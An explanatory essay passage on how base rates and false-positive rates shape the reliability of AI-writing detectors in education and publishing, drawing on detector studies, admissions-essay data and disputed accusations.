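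By mid-2026, the *AI Cheating Lawsuits Tracker* (2026) from GradPilot, a company that sells essay reviews, listed six American lawsuits and no ruling that a detector was itself unlawful. Neither side seems to have expressly argued Bayes' theorem in any reported dispute. The most statistical argument on the list came from a family in Palo Alto, California, who alleged that Turnitin had flagged boys in a class far more often than girls. Cartwright reports in *Family drops lawsuit that disputed PAUSD's claims their son cheated* that they dropped the case after the student changed schools. Such arguments may be more likely to arise in university hearings than in court. In *AI and Plagiarism in Higher Education*, the law firm Steptoe advises universities to let accused students challenge a detector's reliability at hearings.

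### Judging one person by a group's rate

An accused student could fairly object that a base rate describes other people. Robert Matthews, a statistician Tarran quoted, compared judging a student by a group's rate to finding someone guilty because they live in an area known for criminal gangs. Matthews would instead start from the chance that the student would use ChatGPT for that specific assignment.

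Matthews's alternative still needs a starting probability, and an instructor who has never met the student may have little to base one on except the behaviour of similar students. The group's rate can also help the accused, because in a course where hardly anyone uses AI, it is the best reason to doubt a flag. His objection is strongest where AI use is common. If 60% of essays in a course were AI-written, a "more likely than not" standard applied to the base rate alone would convict every student, even those whose essays had not been flagged or read. A university can avoid this by using the group's rate to decide whether to screen and how much to trust a flag, and requiring evidence about the individual essay before it punishes anyone.

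A flag also means less when an instructor screens a whole class than when they test one suspicious essay, because the starting probability is lower. With a sensitivity of 80% and a false-positive rate of 1%, a flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 80. If 2% of a class's essays are AI-written, a flagged essay has a 62% chance of being one of them. If invented references have already led the instructor to put the chance at 50%, the same flag raises it to about 99%. This calculation holds only if the suspicion and the flag rest on different evidence. An instructor who suspects an essay because its prose is flat, and then runs a detector that reacts to flat prose, counts the same evidence twice.

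Derek Newton, who writes a newsletter on academic integrity, compares AI detectors to metal detectors, where an alarm leads to a search rather than an arrest. eSchool News' *Ensuring academic integrity in the AI age* (2025) uses his comparison to argue that every flag should be investigated before any punishment, and treats a writing history of several hours as compelling evidence for the student. If such a history were ten times as likely from an honest writer as from someone using AI, it would cut the probability that a flagged student used AI from 62% to about 14%. An airport search nearly always settles the matter, but an investigation may not, because a student who wrote offline and kept no drafts may have no evidence to offer.

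Checking a flagged essay with a second detector is easy but may add little evidence, because detectors can make the same mistakes, as they did in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Suppose that, among essays the first detector has flagged, the second also flags half of the human-written ones and 90% of the AI-written ones. Its agreement then multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, rather than by another 80.

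### How instructors read a score

Teachers who treat a flag as near-proof would be neglecting the base rate, but there seems to be no experiment on how teachers revise their beliefs after seeing a score. Schnell expects most readers to mistake a percentage score for a probability, but did not test this. Turnitin reported in 2023 that educators had difficulty interpreting its metrics, but did not report what mistakes they made. The idea that teachers neglect base rates is therefore an inference, mainly from experiments with other people and problems, such as Tversky and Kahneman's taxi question.

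Interviews with educators suggest that many distrust detectors. In *Don't Forget the Teachers* (2025), ten of those interviewed relied on intuition to spot AI writing, partly because they knew detectors could be wrong, and three used detectors. People who rely on intuition can also neglect base rates. One of Ostovitz's teachers accused her in a message that included a screenshot showing a 30.76% probability that she had used AI. Taken literally, that figure meant she probably had not.

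## How lower error rates and more AI writing change the calculation, 2025 to 2026

The best commercial detectors now flag far fewer human-written texts than detectors did in 2023, and much more of the writing that teachers and editors receive comes from AI. Both changes make a flag more likely to be correct. The table shows by how much for 10,000 texts and a detector with 95% sensitivity. Its first row is Schnell's example of a 5% false-positive rate and a 1% base rate.

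| False-positive rate | Base rate | Human-written texts flagged | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 495 | 16% |
| 5% | 30% | 350 | 89% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 50 | 66% |
| 0.5% | 30% | 35 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 1 | 99% |
| 0.01% | 30% | 1 | over 99.9% |

A rise in the base rate from 1% to 30% multiplies the prior odds by about 42, so it raises the positive predictive value (PPV) more than a tenfold cut in the false-positive rate would. Even a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate has a PPV of about 97% at a 30% base rate. Innocent writers benefit mainly from a lower false-positive rate. If that rate were 0.01% instead of 1%, Washington State University's estimate of 1,485 wrong flags in a term would fall to 15.

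### Tests on writing from before ChatGPT

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested Pangram, GPTZero, Originality.AI and OpenAI's old detector for GPT-2 text. They collected 1,992 human-written passages from before 2020 and had each of four language models write the same number, matched in topic and length. About half the passages were excerpts from novels. The rest were news articles, blog posts, résumés and reviews of products and restaurants, so the test included no coursework.

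With each detector's threshold set at 0.5, Pangram flagged none of the human passages, Originality.AI 0.1%, GPTZero 0.7% and the GPT-2 detector 95%. Park and colleagues found a similar spread on manuscripts by non-native writers. Only some detectors therefore have low error rates, and a free one that a teacher picks online may have much higher rates.

The detectors wrongly flagged human writing more often when it was short. When Jabarian and Imas tuned the threshold separately for each genre, Pangram flagged no novel excerpts or résumés, which averaged roughly 800 to 970 words. It flagged 0.5% of Amazon reviews, which averaged 80 words, and 0.75% of restaurant reviews. GPTZero flagged 2.4% of Amazon reviews and 1% or less of the texts in every other genre. On passages under 50 words, the highest rate for any genre was 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, though only 160 human passages were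 that short. The tuned results make the detectors look somewhat better than they are, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same passages they used to count errors.

A school may mind a false accusation much more than a missed case. Jabarian and Imas therefore propose a "policy cap", which is the highest false-positive rate the school will accept. The school adjusts each detector's threshold to stay within the cap, then compares how much AI text each detector still catches. At a cap of 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.35% of AI passages, depending on which model wrote them. Originality.AI missed between 0.8% and 23%, and GPTZero missed all of them.

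GPTZero performed better than its result suggests. About 0.7% of the human passages apparently scored at the very top of its scale, so any threshold that cleared them would have cleared every other passage too. With false positives capped at 1%, GPTZero missed at most 2.9% of the AI passages.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, ran a smaller test on detector versions available in June 2026. Its human texts were 495 passages of about 500 words each, all written before 2022 by 99 bloggers, fiction writers and scientists. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none. Originality.ai flagged 19 (4%), 16 of them fiction.

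Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) report the largest and most recent of these tests in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*. They ran detectors on 9,687 English documents that they were confident people had written. Pangram 4.1 flagged none, and Google's general-purpose model Gemini 4 Carbon flagged one. One of the paper's authors works for Pangram Labs. None of the three tests included Turnitin, the detector at issue in most of the university disputes.

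### How much a clean result proves

A detector that produces no false positives in a test can still produce them in use. If its actual false-positive rate is f, the chance that it flags none of n independent human texts is (1 − f)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−fn) when f is small. This chance drops to 5% when fn is about 3, so at the usual 95% confidence level, a test with no false positives on n human texts rules out only rates above roughly 3/n.

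The next table applies this rule to Pangram's three clean results, which come from successive versions of the software. The last column assumes 95% sensitivity and a 1% base rate.

| Test | Human texts, none flagged | Highest false-positive rate not ruled out | PPV at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | 495 | 0.6% | 61% |
| Jabarian and Imas | 1,992 | 0.15% | 86% |
| Desai and colleagues | 9,687 | 0.03% | 97% |

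If 30% of the texts were AI-written, the PPV would be at least 98% in every row, so the remaining uncertainty about a good detector's false-positive rate matters mainly where AI writing is rare.

The rule assumes independent texts, but Epoch AI points out that its passages are not fully independent because it took five from each author. If an author's passages always passed or failed together, the test would be equivalent to 99 independent texts, and the limit would rise to 3%.

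The rule also assumes that the test texts resemble the ones a teacher will check. Undergraduate essays differ from novels and product reviews, and many of the test texts come from public collections. Desai and colleagues note that detectors may have been trained on such collections, which would make them look more accurate than they are. Detectors based on predictability can have the opposite bias. Chris Callison-Burch, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, explains in NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) that text from a language model's own training data is unusually predictable to that model. That may be why one detector gave 98.7% confidence that a machine had written a passage from a book the science blogger Janelle Shane published in 2019.

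### Admissions essays before and after ChatGPT

A better test uses the kind of text an institution screens. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel studied 7,462 applications to an American master's programme in public policy, submitted from 2020 to 2025. Each contained at least five essays of about 250 to 500 words. The 2022 deadline was the day after ChatGPT's release, so the researchers treated every essay from 2020 to 2022 as human-written and every flag on one as a false positive. The ranges below cover those three years.

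| Verdicts counted as a flag | Essays, 2020–22 | Applicants, 2020–22 | Essays, 2025 | Applicants, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero "AI", high confidence | 0.1–0.3% | 0.5–1.4% | 29.4% | 56.1% |
| GPTZero "AI" or "mixed", any confidence | 1.0–1.6% | 4.7–6.8% | 53.7% | 75.6% |
| Pangram "AI" | 0.0–0.1% | 0.2–0.5% | 23.2% | 45.9% |
| Pangram "AI" or "mixed" | 1.4–2.8% | 6.3–11.9% | 34.5% | 63.0% |

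The false-positive rate rises when "mixed" verdicts count as positives because that label requires less evidence of AI writing than "AI" does. GPTZero estimates the probability that a text is AI-written, human-written or a mixture, and reports whichever is most likely. A human essay with a few machine-like passages may be labelled "mixed" even when the evidence is far too weak for an "AI" verdict.

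The rate for applicants is higher than the rate for essays because each applicant submitted at least five essays, any of which could be wrongly flagged. In 2020, under its loosest definition, GPTZero flagged 1.4% of essays and at least one essay from 6.4% of applicants. If errors were independent and each applicant had submitted exactly five essays, 6.8% of applicants would have been flagged, so the false positives in this pool were not heavily concentrated among a few people with an unusual style.

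By 2025 GPTZero flagged 56% of applicants for at least one essay written mainly by AI, although the programme prohibited AI writing. It flagged 29.4% of all essays, which is the relevant figure for judging a single essay. If its false-positive rate was still no higher than 0.3%, at most about 1% of those flags were wrong. Under the loosest definition of AI writing, it flagged 53.7% of essays, so at most about 3% of flags were wrong if the false-positive rate was no higher than the earlier maximum of 1.6%. Nearly all flags would therefore be correct under either definition, but in a pool of 10,000 essays, the strict definition could produce up to 30 wrong flags and the loosest up to 160.

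Unlike Liang in 2023, Isley and colleagues found no evidence of a higher false-positive rate for international applicants or people who had taken an English test. In 2025 GPTZero flagged 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones, a gap that probably reflects real differences in AI use.

The researchers removed headers, essay prompts and stray formatting before the final run that produced these rates. The cleaning changed the verdict on 1,015 essays (2.7%), 865 of them from "AI" to something else. An admissions office that uploads files without cleaning them could see more false positives than the table suggests.

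### Estimating the base rate from flags

The share of texts that a detector flags is not the base rate. If q is the flag rate, it consists of correct flags and wrong ones:

q = s·p + f·(1 − p), and so p = (q − f) / (s − f)

GPTZero flagged 29.4% of the 2025 admissions essays (q), with a false positive rate (f) of about 0.3%. Nobody knows how much AI writing it missed. The base rate of AI writing would be 30% if its sensitivity were 97%, and 37% if it were 80%.

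Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, applied a more elaborate correction to 5.1 million web pages from 2019 to 2026. They estimated false-positive rates from pages older than 2022 and sensitivity from texts of known origin, and let the error rates vary with factors such as language and type of site. For example, an open version of Pangram made fewer false positives than Binoculars on .gov and .edu sites but more on .com sites. About 24% of pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, but only 6% of .edu pages did. For the years before ChatGPT, the corrected estimate was near zero, while the uncorrected flag rate was substantially higher.

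The correction requires an accurate false-positive rate. Suppose a department's detector flags 10% of essays and has a sensitivity of 90%. If the department uses the vendor's false-positive rate of 1%, it will calculate a base rate of 10% and a PPV of 91%. If the true rate on its students' essays is 5%, the base rate is about 6% and the PPV is 53%. Using too low a false-positive rate inflates both the estimated base rate and the estimated PPV, so the department cannot use one to check the other.

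Surveys avoid this circularity but usually measure something else. *Student Generative AI Survey 2026* (Stephenson and Armstrong, 2026) covers 1,054 full-time UK undergraduates polled in December 2025 for the Higher Education Policy Institute. Ninety-four per cent had used generative AI to help with assessed work, most often to explain concepts. Only 25% had ever included AI-generated text in such work after editing it, and 12% had included it directly.

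The 94% includes students who ask ChatGPT to explain a concept and then write the essay themselves, which makes the essay human text. An administrator who used that figure as the base rate would wrongly conclude that practically every flag is right. Even the 12%, like the polls Tarran used, counts students rather than essays. If those students submitted unedited AI text for one assignment out of ten, the base rate would be 1.2%, and about half the flags from a detector with 90% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct.

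### Text that AI has edited

Much of the remaining disagreement about accuracy concerns text that a person wrote and a model then revised. For *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (2026), Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues ran Pangram and GPTZero on 642 abstracts in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Neither detector flagged any of the 306 abstracts from 2013 to 2015. Of the 336 from 2023 to 2025, Pangram flagged 14.9% and GPTZero 8.9%, with the highest rates in theology and the lowest in chemistry.

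Karr and colleagues take the differences between fields as a sign that detectors behave unevenly, though they acknowledge that the recent flags are not confirmed false positives. More AI use in theology and political science explains the pattern at least as well, because the detectors flagged none of the older abstracts in those fields either. By the 3/n rule, the false-positive rate on the older abstracts was at most about 1%. If that limit still holds, at most 7% of Pangram's flags on recent abstracts and 11% of GPTZero's were wrong.

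The study's stronger evidence against detectors comes from abstracts rewritten by AI. The researchers had Google's Gemini 3 Flash improve the prose of each abstract and make it sound more human. Pangram flagged 64% of the refined versions of the older abstracts and 80% of the recent ones, while GPTZero flagged 38% and 49%. Pangram's 80% is its sensitivity if a refined abstract counts as AI-written, but its false-positive rate if the abstract counts as the author's own work. That classification depends on what the university or journal allows.

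The share of flags that are correct can depend heavily on whether a university allows students to polish their essays with AI. Suppose students submit 1,000 essays: 100 drafted by AI, 400 they wrote themselves and polished with AI, and 500 they wrote without AI. A detector that flags 95% of the drafted essays, 64% of the polished ones and 0.5% of the rest produces about 354 flags. Over 99% of these are correct if the university prohibits AI polishing, but 27% are if it allows it. In both cases, only two or three of the flagged students wrote without AI.

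Researchers also differ on how much AI editing makes a text count as AI-written. Desai and colleagues count some human texts in their test set as AI prose even though a model changed only about 2% of the words. Pangram applies its "AI-assisted" label only above a certain amount of editing. Desai and colleagues therefore did not score Pangram on edited texts, so its near-perfect results apply only to texts written entirely by a person or entirely by a model.

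People can also edit text to hide AI use. When Karr and colleagues put the rewrites through Undetectable AI, a "humanizer" designed to make machine text pass as human, the detectors flagged no more than about 4% of them. Jabarian and Imas had tried another humanizer, StealthGPT, and found that Pangram still missed no more than 5% of the AI passages in any genre, while GPTZero missed between 26% and 77%. Epoch AI found that 10% to 18% of AI passages went undetected when a model was simply asked to imitate a particular author's style.

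Evasion also makes the remaining flags less reliable. In a group with a 30% base rate and a 0.5% false-positive rate, the PPV would fall from 99% to 77% if evasion cut the detector's sensitivity from 95% to 4%. The detector would flag the same number of innocent writers, but they would make up nearly a quarter of the people it flagged.

### Writers and editors

Publishing has the same problem but fewer procedures for resolving it. Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter with more than 20 years' experience, told NPR that a prospective client had rejected her writing sample after several detectors flagged it, though she had written it all herself. The client confirmed the screening but said she had chosen another writer for experience and fit. The value of those flags depended on what share of professional ghostwriters submit AI-written samples, and a client comparing a handful of applicants has little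 basis for estimating that. McGraw now avoids em dashes and leaves out some commas, hoping to look human.

A detector's flags are more reliable when a larger share of submissions is AI-written. The science fiction magazine *Clarkesworld* received about 1,100 submissions a month in 2021 and twice that by February 2023, when its editor, Neil Clarke, temporarily closed submissions. If all the extra submissions were AI-written, the base rate was about 50%. At that rate, 99% of the flags from a detector with 95% sensitivity and a 1% false-positive rate would be correct, but the detector would still wrongly flag about 11 human authors a month.

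Clarke does not screen manuscripts with detectors, though he thinks some could help overwhelmed editors who check the findings. He told NPR that "submissions should end in rejection, not an accusation". Because a wrong accusation can ruin a writer's reputation and a wrong rejection loses them one sale, an editor could reasonably reject a story on a probability too low to justify accusing its author of cheating.

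When a literary prize is involved, an accusation of AI use becomes public. In May 2026 critics accused the eventual winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize of using AI. Desai and colleagues report that an inquiry cleared the author. In October the Caine Prize for African Writing put its winning story under review after a journalist reported that a commercial detector had flagged nearly all of the text. The author denied using AI, and Visokay and colleagues, who described the case that month, knew of no conclusive finding.

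Such cases are hard to judge from outside because the public hears only about the stories that get flagged. If readers ran 2,000 published stories through a detector with a 0.1% false-positive rate, they should expect about two flags even if no author had used AI. To judge either flag, an outsider would need to know how many other stories people had checked and how common AI writing was among them.
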